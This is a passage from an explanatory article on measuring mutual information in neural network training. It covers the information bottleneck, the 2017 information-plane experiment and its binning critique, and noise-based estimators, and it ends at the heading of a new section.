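# Measuring Shannon information in the training of deep neural networks, and using it to interpret them

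## What does it mean to measure information in a network as it trains?

Shannon information is a family of quantities, chiefly entropy, which measures how uncertain something is, and mutual information, which measures how much that uncertainty falls when something else becomes known. Claude Shannon built a theory around them in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to work out how much traffic a telegraph or telephone line could carry. Since 2015 researchers have also applied it to deep neural networks, the layered functions behind image recognition and language models, hoping to describe in bits what a network takes from its data as it trains. But in an ordinary network the most direct quantity, the mutual information between the input and a layer, is often infinite, or else stays constant throughout training. Researchers have therefore built several measurable substitutes, which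 do not all measure the same thing.

Shannon ignored the meaning of messages because his engineering problem depended only on each message being one of a set of possible messages. Similarly, if we measure 3 bits of information in a layer, we learn how finely its activations separate the possible inputs, but not which features of the inputs determine that separation.

### The network and what changes in it

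In a network that classifies pictures, an input $X$ is a picture and its label $Y$ is the name of the object in it. The two come from a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ that nobody knows in full. The architecture fixes the number of layers, the number of units in each and the connections between them. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of adjustable numbers, adds an offset and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting vector of activations is the layer's representation, $T$ (or $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on, counting from the input). The matrices and offsets from all the layers make up the weights, $W$. With the weights fixed, an ordinary network is deterministic, meaning that the same picture always gives the same activations.

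Training starts from random weights and a training set $D$ of labelled examples. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch from $D$ at each step, calculates how the average error on the batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

$$W_{s+1} = W_s - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(W_s)$$

Here $s$ counts the steps, $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. Only $W$ changes during training. The pictures, labels and architecture are the same at step 100,000 as at step 0, so any quantity that involves only $X$ and $Y$ stays constant. A measure of learning therefore has to involve $W$ or something that depends on it.

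*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) treats a whole layer, however many units it has, as a single random variable $T$, which is random only because the input is. Most later work on activations also treats a layer as a single variable.

### Entropy, code length and the loss

Learning that an outcome with probability $p$ happened gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Gouverneur (2021), in *Introduction to Information Theory and its applications in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a submarine hidden in one of 25 squares. The first guess misses with probability 24/25, so a miss gives 0.06 bits, while a hit gives 4.64 bits. A player who misses three times and then hits gets about 0.18 bits from the misses and 4.46 from the hit. The total is again 4.64 bits, or $\log_2 25$, because in both cases the player ends up knowing which square the submarine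 is in.

Entropy is the average of this quantity over outcomes:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

With the natural logarithm in place of $\log_2$, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome that was certain in advance has 0, and $n$ equally likely outcomes have $\log_2 n$, the most that $n$ outcomes can have. Shannon derived the formula from a few requirements on any sensible measure of uncertainty, but he thought its real justification lay in its consequences. The main consequence is that a long message of $N$ independent symbols takes about $N \cdot H(X)$ bits to specify. For example, if four symbols occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 average 1.75 bits per symbol. This equals the entropy, and no uniquely decodable code has a shorter average length.

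A code for the wrong distribution wastes bits. A flat two-bit code, ideal for four equally likely symbols, spends 2 bits per symbol on that same source, 0.25 more than necessary. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution $p$ and the distribution $q$ for which the code is ideal:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same.

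The loss that most classifiers and language models minimise is already a code length. For an input $x$ the network outputs a probability $q_W(y|x)$ for every possible label, and the cross-entropy loss on the example is $\log\,(1/q_W(y|x))$, evaluated at the true label. Rounding aside, an ideal code needs exactly that much to send the label to someone who already has the input and the network. On average over the data distribution,

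$$\text{loss} = H(Y|X) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,q_W(y|x)\big)$$

where the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, when one knows the input. No network can remove that term, so training works on the other one. For example, a classifier that spreads its guesses evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits per label. If training brings the loss on new pictures down to 0.10 nats, the label costs 0.14 bits to send. On the training set itself the loss can fall even below $H(Y|X)$, because the weights may come to hold a record of the particular labels. The code then looks cheap only because nobody has counted the cost of sending the weights.

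### Mutual information, with four inputs

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X|T) = D_{KL}\big(p(x,t)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(t)\big)$$

The first form, which needs $X$ to be discrete with finite entropy, is the average reduction in uncertainty about $X$ from observing the other variable. The second is the average extra code length from coding the two variables as if they were independent. Mutual information is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

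Mutual information is an average reduction in uncertainty, so a single observation can still increase uncertainty. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, give an example in which a variable $X$ equals 1 if at least one of two fair coins shows heads. Its entropy is 0.81 bits. Learning that the second coin shows tails raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, and learning that it shows heads removes it. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits. The mutual information measured for a layer is likewise an average over inputs.

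Now say a network has just four inputs, a, b, c and d, each with probability 1/4. Inputs a and b belong to one class, and c and d to the other. Then $H(X)$ is 2 bits and $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If a layer gives each input its own activation vector, the vector identifies both the input and its class. No uncertainty remains about either, so $I(X;T) = 2 - 0 = 2$ bits and $I(T;Y) = 1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

Now suppose training moves the weights until a and b share one vector, and c and d share another. An observer who sees the vector is left with two equally likely inputs, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so $I(X;T) = 2 - 1 = 1$ bit. The vector still determines the class, so $I(T;Y)$ is still 1 bit. The KL form gives the same value for $I(X;T)$, because every pair of input and vector that occurs has probability 1/4, independence would give it 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1 bit.

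| What the layer does | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separates all four inputs | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Merges a with b, and c with d | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Merges a with c, and b with d | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Gives all four the same vector | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two middle layers are equally informative about the input, but one has dropped a bit that the task does not need, while the other has dropped the only bit it needs. This is why work on activations usually tracks both a layer's information about the input and its information about the correct output, as coordinates in the "information plane".

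### Two properties behind the later disputes

The first property is that mutual information does not change under invertible transformations. If a function $g$ can be undone, then $I(X;g(T)) = I(X;T)$. Rotating, stretching or swapping the four activation vectors leaves the layer's values at 2 bits and 1 bit.

The second is the data processing inequality, by which processing cannot increase information. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $T$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;T)$. A network's layers form such a chain, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby set out, so with the weights fixed

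$$H(X) \ge I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2) \ge \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(X;Y) \ge I(T_1;Y) \ge I(T_2;Y) \ge \dots$$

Polyanskiy and Wu's proof is short. The information that $T$ and $Z$ together give about $X$ splits in two ways:

$$I(X;T) + I(X;Z|T) = I(X;Z) + I(X;T|Z)$$

The second term on the left is zero because $Z$ adds no information once $T$ is known, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* shows that the first property then follows from the second. Neither applying $g$ nor then applying its inverse can increase the information, and the two steps together return it to its original value, so $g$ must leave it unchanged.

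In the third row of the table, then, no later layer can recover the class, however large that layer is. But the inequality compares layers within one pass at one setting of the weights, so it doesn't limit how $I(X;T)$ for a given layer rises or falls from one training step to the next.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby remark that the first property has a serious drawback. When the label is a deterministic function of the input, shuffling the inputs at random doesn't change the mutual information between input and label, so it is the same for a simple rule and a very complicated one. For example, suppose four inputs lie at the corners of a square, with each class on opposite corners, so that no straight line separates the classes. A later layer that moves the points so that a line does separate them has done something useful, but $I(T;Y)$ is 1 bit both before and after. An observer with unlimited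 computing power could tell the classes apart in either arrangement, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces difficulties of this kind partly to the assumption of such an observer in Shannon's theory.

### Information between what, and given what?

"The information in the network" has no value until one says which variables it lies between, under which distribution, and given what.

The choice of input distribution can greatly change $I(X;T)$, even when the network stays the same. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If each is equally likely, $H(X)$ is $\log_2 60{,}000$, about 15.9 bits, and so is $I(X;T)$ for any layer, trained or untrained, that gives each image a different vector. If we instead model the pixels as continuous, $I(X;T)$ can be infinite for the same layer.

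Whether we condition on the weights matters as much. Polyanskiy and Wu take two independent fair bits and a third bit that is 1 when the first two differ. If the first bit is an input, the second a weight and the third the output, an observer who doesn't know the weight learns nothing about the input from the output (0 bits), while one who knows the weight can recover the input exactly (1 bit). In a real network, fixing the weights $W$ lets us ask about one particular network, whereas leaving $W$ random makes the question about a training procedure, averaged over the networks it might have produced. Two of those networks may do the same task in quite different ways internally.

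Some choices of variables avoid the trouble with deterministic networks. For example, the mutual information between the third and eighth words of a language model's reply, given the prompt and the weights, is an ordinary finite quantity, because the model picks its words partly at random.

### Where researchers have measured

Researchers first studied the information in a network's activations. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this work began with a 2015 proposal by Tishby and Zaslavsky to describe each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the output. The randomness comes from the choice of input, and the question is which distinctions between inputs are still present at a given layer.

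Other researchers measure how much information about the training set $D$ has ended up in the weights $W$. They can use the mutual information $I(D;W)$, which is defined over many possible training sets, or the code length of one network's weights relative to a distribution fixed before seeing the data.

The loss curve provides a measure of information that doesn't require access to the network's internals. If every example is new when it arrives, its loss is the code length needed to send its label using a model trained only on the earlier examples. These lengths add up to the length of a prequential code for the whole dataset.

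A fourth approach measures what a limited decoder, such as a linear classifier, can read out of a layer. Unlike mutual information, this usable information can rise from one layer to the next. When the four inputs are at the corners of the square, the best linear decoder gets 0 bits about the class, but it gets the full bit after a later layer moves the points apart.

### What a useful measure has to do

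A measurement of information in a network has to be finite, but *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) notes that mutual information between continuous variables can be infinite. Polyanskiy and Wu give the simplest example, a continuous variable and an exact copy of itself. Noise makes the number finite. If both signal and noise are Gaussian (bell-curved), the mutual information between the signal and its noisy copy is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+r)$ bits, where $r$ is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. A ratio of 15 gives 2 bits, a ratio of 255 gives 4, and the figure grows without limit as the noise shrinks. If the network has no noise of its own, the person measuring has to choose some, and the result depends partly on that choice.

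The measure also has to change as the network learns. A finite measure can stay constant, like the 15.9 bits for MNIST. In a network made entirely of invertible layers, $I(X;T)$ is the same at every layer and every training step, including for random weights that do nothing useful.

Researchers must also be able to estimate the quantity from the available data. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby could calculate their values directly because their network had only 4,096 possible inputs. They sorted each activation into one of 30 intervals, so a layer of ten units has 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible cells. With samples from a realistic dataset, nearly every input could fall in its own cell, and counting would then reveal little beyond the number of samples. More refined estimators also have limits. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* mentions one from 2020, for image-recognition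 networks, that did not scale to the widths of standard designs such as VGG and ResNet.

Finally, we have to be able to say what the number measures. The *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) caution that in a deterministic network, an estimate from rounded activations can track how tightly the activations cluster without reflecting a unique loss of information. It is reasonable to ask about either clustering or information loss, but a layer's activations can be clustered at a training step even though the layer has discarded nothing about the input.

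## How can training be drawn as a path of mutual information?

The information plane plots each layer of a network as a point, with the layer's information about the input, $I(X;T)$, on the horizontal axis and its information about the label, $I(T;Y)$, on the vertical axis. As training changes the weights, the point moves and traces a path. The plane comes from the information bottleneck, an older method for summarising data, which also provides a theoretical limit to compare the layers with.

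### Trading input bits for label bits

In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) wanted to define which part of a signal $X$ is relevant, a question that Shannon had left out. In one of their examples, a transcript of recorded speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave but keeps all the words. It loses the speaker's voice, which matters only to someone who wants to know who is speaking. The existing theory of lossy compression required the user to choose a function that scored each kind of error. Tishby and colleagues replaced that function with a second variable $Y$, such as the words or the speaker's name, and counted information about $X$ as relevant if it helped to predict $Y$.

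A summary $T$ comes from an encoder $p(t|x)$, which may assign inputs to summaries partly at random. The best encoder is the one that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input we are willing to keep to gain one bit about the label. At $\beta = 0$ the best encoder gives every input the same summary, and as $\beta$ grows it keeps finer detail. Since $T$ cannot hold more information about the label than about the input, keeping any information can be worthwhile only when $\beta$ is above 1.

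For example, take four equally likely inputs with noisy labels. Input a belongs to the first of two classes with probability 1, b with probability 0.8, c with 0.2 and d with 0. An encoder that merges a with b, and c with d, keeps 1 bit about the input and 0.53 bits about the label. An encoder that separates all four keeps 2 bits and 0.64 bits, so the second bit about the input adds only 0.11 bits about the label. If we compare just these two encoders and one that discards everything, it's best to discard everything when $\beta$ is below about 1.9, to keep one bit when it is between 1.9 and 9.3, and to keep both when it is higher.

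Random encoders fill in the steps between these cases. Tishby and colleagues proved that an optimal encoder has the form

$$p(t|x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\,\exp\big(-\beta\, D_{KL}[\,p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t)\,]\big)$$

where $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input is thus more likely to go to a summary whose label probabilities resemble its own, and $\beta$ controls how strict the matching is. The right-hand side depends on the encoder itself, through $p(t)$ and $p(y|t)$, so their algorithm starts from a guess and updates the three distributions in turn until they agree. It can settle on a solution that is not the best one. It also needs the full joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody has for photographs or text. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, think the problem is probably impossible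 to solve for complicated distributions, even numerically. Jointly Gaussian variables are an exception with an exact solution, and *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) uses that case to present $I(X;T)$ as the cost of an encoding and $I(T;Y)$ as its quality.

Plotting the best achievable pair of values for every $\beta$ gives the information curve. It starts at the origin, has slope $1/\beta$ at each point, and flattens out at the height $I(X;Y)$, which is all the information the input holds about the label. No encoder, neural or otherwise, can reach a point above the curve, because the curve depends only on the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy show that the curve also gives the fewest bits per input that a sender needs so that a receiver who wants only the label can predict it with a given average log loss.

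### Plotting the layers of a network

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed treating every layer of a deep network as such a summary. The layers of a trained network form a chain, so by the data processing inequality they lie along a path on the information plane that runs left and never up from input to output. A good layer would keep as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the layer before it, which would put it near the curve.

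In their theoretical proposal, Tishby and Zaslavsky plotted a hypothesised path and did not measure any networks. They saw no reason to believe that the training algorithms of the time would reach the optimal point, and hoped that new algorithms would bring the layers closer to it.

Their case for wanting layers further to the left rests on a bound for finite samples. With $n$ training examples, the true $I(T;Y)$ can differ from the value calculated on the sample by an amount of order

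$$\frac{K\,|\mathcal{Y}|}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad K \approx 2^{I(X;T)}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $K$ is the effective number of different summaries. Removing one bit about the input halves this term, which is as good as having four times as much data. With two classes and 10,000 examples, and ignoring the constant in front, the term is 0.04 bits for a layer that keeps 1 bit about the input and about 82 bits for a layer that keeps 12. Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on new examples. The bound doesn't support so strong a conclusion: an allowance of 82 bits of error on a label that holds at most 1 bit tells us nothing about the 12-bit layer, so it can't show that such a layer generalises badly.

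### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer at successive points in training, so that each layer traces its own path. They needed a task with a known joint distribution, so they made one up. Each input assigns a binary value to each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and an input entropy of 12 bits. The label depends only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. These properties sort the patterns into 64 groups, and knowing a pattern's group is enough to predict its label as well as possible. Identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, so at least half of the input's 12 bits are irrelevant to the label.

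To produce the label, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby calculated a number from each pattern and compared it with a threshold that splits the patterns about evenly. They then softened the result with a sigmoid function, which makes the labels of patterns near the threshold slightly uncertain. The sigmoid was steep enough to keep $I(X;Y)$ at about 0.99 bits. With soft labels, each value of $\beta$ picks out one point on the information curve, whereas with fully deterministic labels the curve is a straight line up to its flat top and one value of $\beta$ covers the whole slope. They also proposed the noise as a way to make mutual information sensitive to how complicated a rule is, since the label probabilities now reflect a pattern's distance from the class boundary. This only partly solves the problem, because shuffling the patterns together with their label probabilities still leaves every value unchanged.

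The standard network was fully connected, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units (the caption of the main plot lists slightly different widths). The final layer used a sigmoid, and the other layers used tanh, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Training used SGD on the cross-entropy loss, with no explicit penalty on large weights or complicated representations. Each of the 50 trained copies had its own random starting weights and its own random training sample, usually 85% of the patterns.

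To place one layer on the plane at one moment in training, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed at their current values.
2. Feed in all 4,096 patterns, including those outside the training sample, and record the layer's activations.
3. Divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, each about 0.067 wide, and replace every activation with the number of its bin. A layer of three units then gives each pattern a code such as (4, 30, 17).
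4. Count how many patterns share each code. Write $\hat T$ for the binned layer. The pattern fully determines the code, so $I(X;\hat T)$ is simply the entropy $H(\hat T)$.
5. Average the label probabilities of the patterns that share a code. This gives $p(y|\hat t)$, and from it $I(\hat T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|\hat T)$.

Two patterns have different codes only if at least one unit puts them in different bins. For a single unit, activations of 0.01 and 0.05 fall in the same bin, while 0.05 and 0.08 fall in different ones. If every pattern has its own code, the layer is at 12 bits on the horizontal axis. If the patterns fall evenly into 64 codes, it is at 6 bits, and if they fall evenly into two, it is at 1 bit. All the values plotted in 2017 were calculated from binned activations, so they depend on the width of the bins.

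Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the calculation for each layer through about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and averaged the paths over the 50 networks.

### Fitting, then compression

At the start of training, when the weights were random, the deeper layers held little information about the label. This information rose quickly over the first few hundred epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby expected this fitting phase, since lowering the cross-entropy loss should raise $I(T;Y)$.

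To the researchers' surprise, the layers' information about the input then fell for the rest of training, which was most of it. Nothing in the loss function required this, and shrinking weights could not explain it, because the weights were growing at the time. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended near one another. The same two phases appeared on a different task, a non-symmetric rule known as a committee machine.

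The binned values were measured to rise and fall in these two phases, but the claim that compression makes networks generalise is an inference. In 2017 Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning. In the revised text in his doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Shwartz-Ziv (the spelling of his name varies) only suspects that it helps.

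Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own results with small training samples don't fit the stronger version well. When the networks trained on just 5% of the patterns, about 205 of them, the layers still compressed but lost label information while doing so. They attributed this loss largely to the compression phase itself. With 85% of the patterns, label information mostly kept rising during compression. So we can't tell from a fall in $I(X;T)$ alone whether the layers are gaining or losing label information.

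The vertical axis, $I(T;Y)$, measures what an ideal decoder could recover about $Y$ from a layer, rather than the network's own accuracy. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat it as a stand-in for performance on new examples because they calculate it over all 4,096 patterns, but Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that nobody has established a rigorous connection between it and the generalisation error. Researchers later disagreed mainly about whether networks on other tasks compress at all.

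### From drift to diffusion

To explain compression, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the size of each layer's average SGD gradient with how much the gradient varied between batches. Until about epoch 350 the average was much larger, so successive steps mostly pointed in similar directions and the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After that the variation was much larger, and the weights moved more like a randomly diffusing particle. This change came at about the same epoch as the switch from fitting to compression.

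The thesis adds a better test of the timing. Shwartz-Ziv varied the batch size and recorded, for each size, when the gradients changed character and when compression began. The two times were roughly linearly related. This makes a coincidence less likely, but batch size affects the pace of training as a whole, so it could shift both times without one event causing the other.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argue that random diffusion spreads the weights as widely as the training error allows, which maximises the entropy of their distribution, and that this in turn maximises $H(X|T)$, the uncertainty about the input given the layer. Since $H(X)$ is constant, $I(X;T)$ then has to fall. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the 2017 paper contains no rigorous derivation of this. The step from weights to activations looks weakest, because a wide spread of possible weights describes a collection of networks,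 and it doesn't follow that any single network in it gives different inputs the same activations.

On MNIST, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby checked the gradients but did not measure the information in the layers. They found the same transition in the gradients and took it as reason enough to expect compression.

### Closeness to the curve, and the number of layers

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby knew the joint distribution, so they could calculate the information curve and compare the trained layers with it. For each layer, they put its label probabilities $p(y|t)$ into the formula for the optimal encoder and searched for the $\beta$ that minimized the average KL divergence between this encoder and the layer's actual one. The five layers they tested lay very close to the curve, and the slope of the curve at each layer matched the $\beta$ found for it. Deeper layers had a smaller $\beta$, as we'd expect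 if they keep less detail.

Wide early layers can easily lie close to the curve because it is flat at the top. Any layer that keeps all the label information reaches the curve's height, even an untrained one that gives each pattern its own code. The match between encoders is a more demanding test, particularly for the narrow later layers, though it too relies on binned activations. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also suggested that ordinary training finds bottleneck solutions in general, and hypothesized that the layers settle near critical points of the curve, where the best encoder changes its structure.

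They also trained networks with one to six hidden layers on 80% of the patterns, again with 50 repeats each. With one hidden layer, the network had not reached a good value of $I(T;Y)$ after 10,000 epochs. With six, they report that the output layer had all the relevant information within 400 epochs, although Goldfeld and Polyanskiy read the plotted value for the last hidden layer as about 0.7 bits. Compression was also quicker in the deeper networks, and it began in the layers nearest the output.

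The explanation again comes from simple diffusion, where the time needed to gain a given amount of entropy grows exponentially with that amount. If one layer has to remove 6 nats, the time is proportional to $e^6$, or about 403. If six layers remove 1 nat each, starting from what the previous layer has already compressed, the total is proportional to $6e$, or about 16. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the faster training in their networks but not the exponential law, which they took from simple diffusion. Their deeper networks also had narrower final hidden layers, because the first hidden layer always had 12 units and each further one had two fewer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

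### What the plot offers an interpreter

The activations of a layer of ten units can't be compared in any obvious way with those of a layer of seven units in another network. The information plane reduces each layer to two numbers on the same scale. Because invertible transformations leave these numbers unchanged, one can in principle compare networks of different widths and depths, or the same network at different times, and measure all of them against the same curve.

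Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the plot to study how the amount of training data, from 3% to 85% of the patterns, affects each layer. The early layers hardly moved, because even random weights preserve most of the information there. With more data, the deeper layers kept more information about the label, and the middle layers also kept more about the input, presumably because a larger sample makes more details of the input useful. A test accuracy curve would show the improvement but not where in the network it occurs.

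They found that networks with very different weights arrived at nearly the same points, and that the incoming weights of different neurons within a layer were almost uncorrelated. From this they inferred something much broader, that a huge number of different networks perform about equally well and that interpreting a single neuron or weight is "practically meaningless". Elsewhere in the paper they say only that such attempts "can be meaningless".

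The evidence supports the narrower claim that if two networks reach the same point in the information plane with different weights, the point doesn't determine what each neuron does, and an account of a neuron in one network may not apply to the other. A neuron could still have a clear and stable role within its own network, such as responding to one feature of the input. The information plane couldn't reveal that role, because its coordinates stay the same under any invertible mixing of the neurons in a layer.

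## Why does the measure break down in ordinary networks, and how can it be repaired?

In a deterministic tanh network, the mutual information $I(X;T)$ equals the entropy of the input at every layer for almost any weights, so it cannot fall during training. The 2017 experiment used such a network, and the layers' measured information about the input fell for most of training because of the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rounded the activations into bins. Other researchers then had to find out what the binned values had measured and define a quantity that does change with the weights.

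### Why the true value stays constant

Take a unit in the first layer that computes $\tanh(w\cdot x+b)$, where $w$ holds its incoming weights. Tanh is strictly increasing, so the unit can give two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ the same activation only if

$$w\cdot(x-x')=0$$

The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with no thickness in the space of all possible weights, like a plane in a room. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing on it. The 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task make 8,386,560 pairs, each with its own slice, but together the slices still have zero volume. So for almost all weights, the unit gives every input a different activation. The second layer then receives 4,096 different vectors, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer.

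At every layer, then, the vector identifies the input, so $H(X|T)=0$ and

$$I(X;T)=H(X)=\ln 4096\approx 8.3\text{ nats}$$

or 12 bits. The layer's information about the label is constant too, at $I(X;Y)$. Making the layers narrower doesn't help. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out, a network can keep its inputs apart through arbitrarily small variations in the activations, and a single unit is enough for this.

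For continuous inputs, the information that a unit's activation carries about the input is infinite. Suppose the activation is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we round it to 1,000 levels, the rounded value has an entropy of about 10 bits, all of it information about the input, because the input determines the activation. A million levels give about 20 bits, and the total grows without limit as we add levels. Rounding can't add information, so the unrounded activation must carry infinitely many bits.

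Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also restate a more general theorem by Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger, which covers layers with more units than the input has dimensions. The theorem requires part of the input distribution to have a continuous density. The activation function must either be smooth with a slope that is always positive, like tanh, or stretch and shrink distances only by bounded factors, like leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative values by a small constant). Under these conditions, $I(X;T)$ is infinite at every layer for almost all weights. Ordinary ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so it can map different inputs to the same output. But then the bottleneck objective is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same under most small changes to the weights and jumps under others.

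### What the bins measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the 2017 calculation with bins of different widths. As the bins shrank, the estimates approached 8.3 nats. With bins 0.0001 wide, they were close to that value for all five hidden layers at almost every epoch. Wider bins gave curves that rose and fell, with shapes that depended heavily on the width. But at every width, the estimate for the last hidden layer fell towards the end of training.

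The binned values could change because training moved the activation vectors closer together or further apart. The binned information equals the entropy $H(\hat T)$ of the binned layer, which is high when the vectors spread over many bins and low when they gather in a few. But the experimenter chooses the bin width, and the network does not round its activations to these bins in training or in use. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy conclude that, strictly speaking, there was nothing to estimate, because the true value of the information is known in advance.

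Binning also removes the two properties that made mutual information attractive. One is the data processing inequality. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that it need not hold for estimates, even in an ordinary feed-forward network. For example, activations of 0.01 and 0.05 share one of the 2017 bins. If the next layer multiplies them by 3 and applies tanh, they become 0.03 and 0.15, which fall in different bins. The binned information then rises from one layer to the next, although the later layer has received no new information about the input.

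Mutual information is also invariant under invertible transformations, but the binned estimate is not. If a unit's activations fill the whole range from −1 to 1, they occupy all 30 bins. If we shrink them by a factor of ten, they occupy only four, although the next layer could undo the change with weights ten times as large. A fall in the binned value may therefore reflect a change of scale rather than a loss of information.

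### Adding noise to the network itself

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a network in which $I(X;T)$ depends on the weights. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, and trained the network with the noise in place:

$$T_\ell=f_\ell(T_{\ell-1})+Z_\ell,\qquad Z_\ell\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the usual function of layer $\ell$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is independent for each unit. Other researchers add noise to the weights instead, to study a different question. Each input now produces a cloud of possible vectors. If two clouds lie much closer together than $\sigma$, an observer can hardly tell which of the two inputs produced a given vector. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so it blurs the activations much as bins of a similar size would.

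Noise added only during measurement has the same defect as binning, because it isn't part of the network's own computation. If the noise is also present during training, distinctions much smaller than $\sigma$ are of little use to later layers, so training has to make the useful distinctions larger. The data processing inequality also holds again, because each layer receives the noisy output of the one before.

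This is useful only if noisy networks resemble ordinary ones. To check, Goldfeld and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, on the MNIST digits. They repeated this from eight random starts at each noise level:

| Training | Errors on validation images |
|---|---|
| No noise | 50 ± 4.6 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| $\sigma$ = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
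| $\sigma$ = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

Noise of up to about 0.1 did no visible harm. But the errors were counted with the noise switched off, so the table shows how well a network works after training with noise, not while the noise is on. With small noise, the activations also pointed in similar directions to those of the noiseless network, though the match was weaker in the two middle layers. The networks being compared started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order, which should help them match.

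### Estimating the information, and the cost of width

In a noisy network, we can write the mutual information as

$$I(X;T)=h(T)-\mathbb{E}_x\,h(T\,|\,X=x)$$

where $h$ is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables, with a density in place of probabilities.

To estimate $h(T)$, Goldfeld and colleagues run the inputs through the network and record the layer's activations just before adding that layer's noise. They know the noise distribution, so they approximate the distribution of $T$ by centering a Gaussian on each recorded point and averaging the Gaussians. The entropy of this mixture has no formula, so they estimate it by drawing random points from the mixture and averaging the logarithm of one over the density at those points.

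To estimate $h(T|X=x)$, they feed in the same input $x$ many times. Noise in the earlier layers produces a slightly different point each time, and they calculate the entropy from these points as they did from the recorded ones. They then average this entropy over the inputs and subtract it from $h(T)$ to estimate the mutual information $I(X;T)$.

They also proved a bound on the error. For a layer of $d$ units with bounded activations and $n$ samples, the expected error is at most

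$$\frac{8c^{d}+d\,\ln(1+1/\sigma^2)}{4\sqrt n}$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$, $d$ or the distribution of the inputs. Each additional unit multiplies the main term by $c$, so keeping the error the same takes about $c^2$ times as many samples. A better method couldn't remove this exponential growth, because any good estimator for the problem needs exponentially many samples in the worst case. More noise makes the estimation easier, since it smooths out fine structure in the activations.

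For the noisy version of the 2017 network, the theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most about 0.8 nats, a tenth of the vertical scale of Goldfeld and colleagues' plot. They used 4 million, after finding that more samples didn't change the results. This check is reassuring but weaker than the theorem's guarantee because, as they note, estimates can agree with one another and still all be off by the same amount, and no empirical test detects this bias.

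Goldfeld and colleagues also derived a minimum number of samples needed to make the bias negligible in the worst case. With noise of about 0.1, a layer of $d$ units needs at least $2^{0.99d}$ samples. The MNIST network has a layer of 128 units, which would need more than $10^{38}$ samples, so they tracked the mutual information only in small networks.

### Four inputs and one neuron

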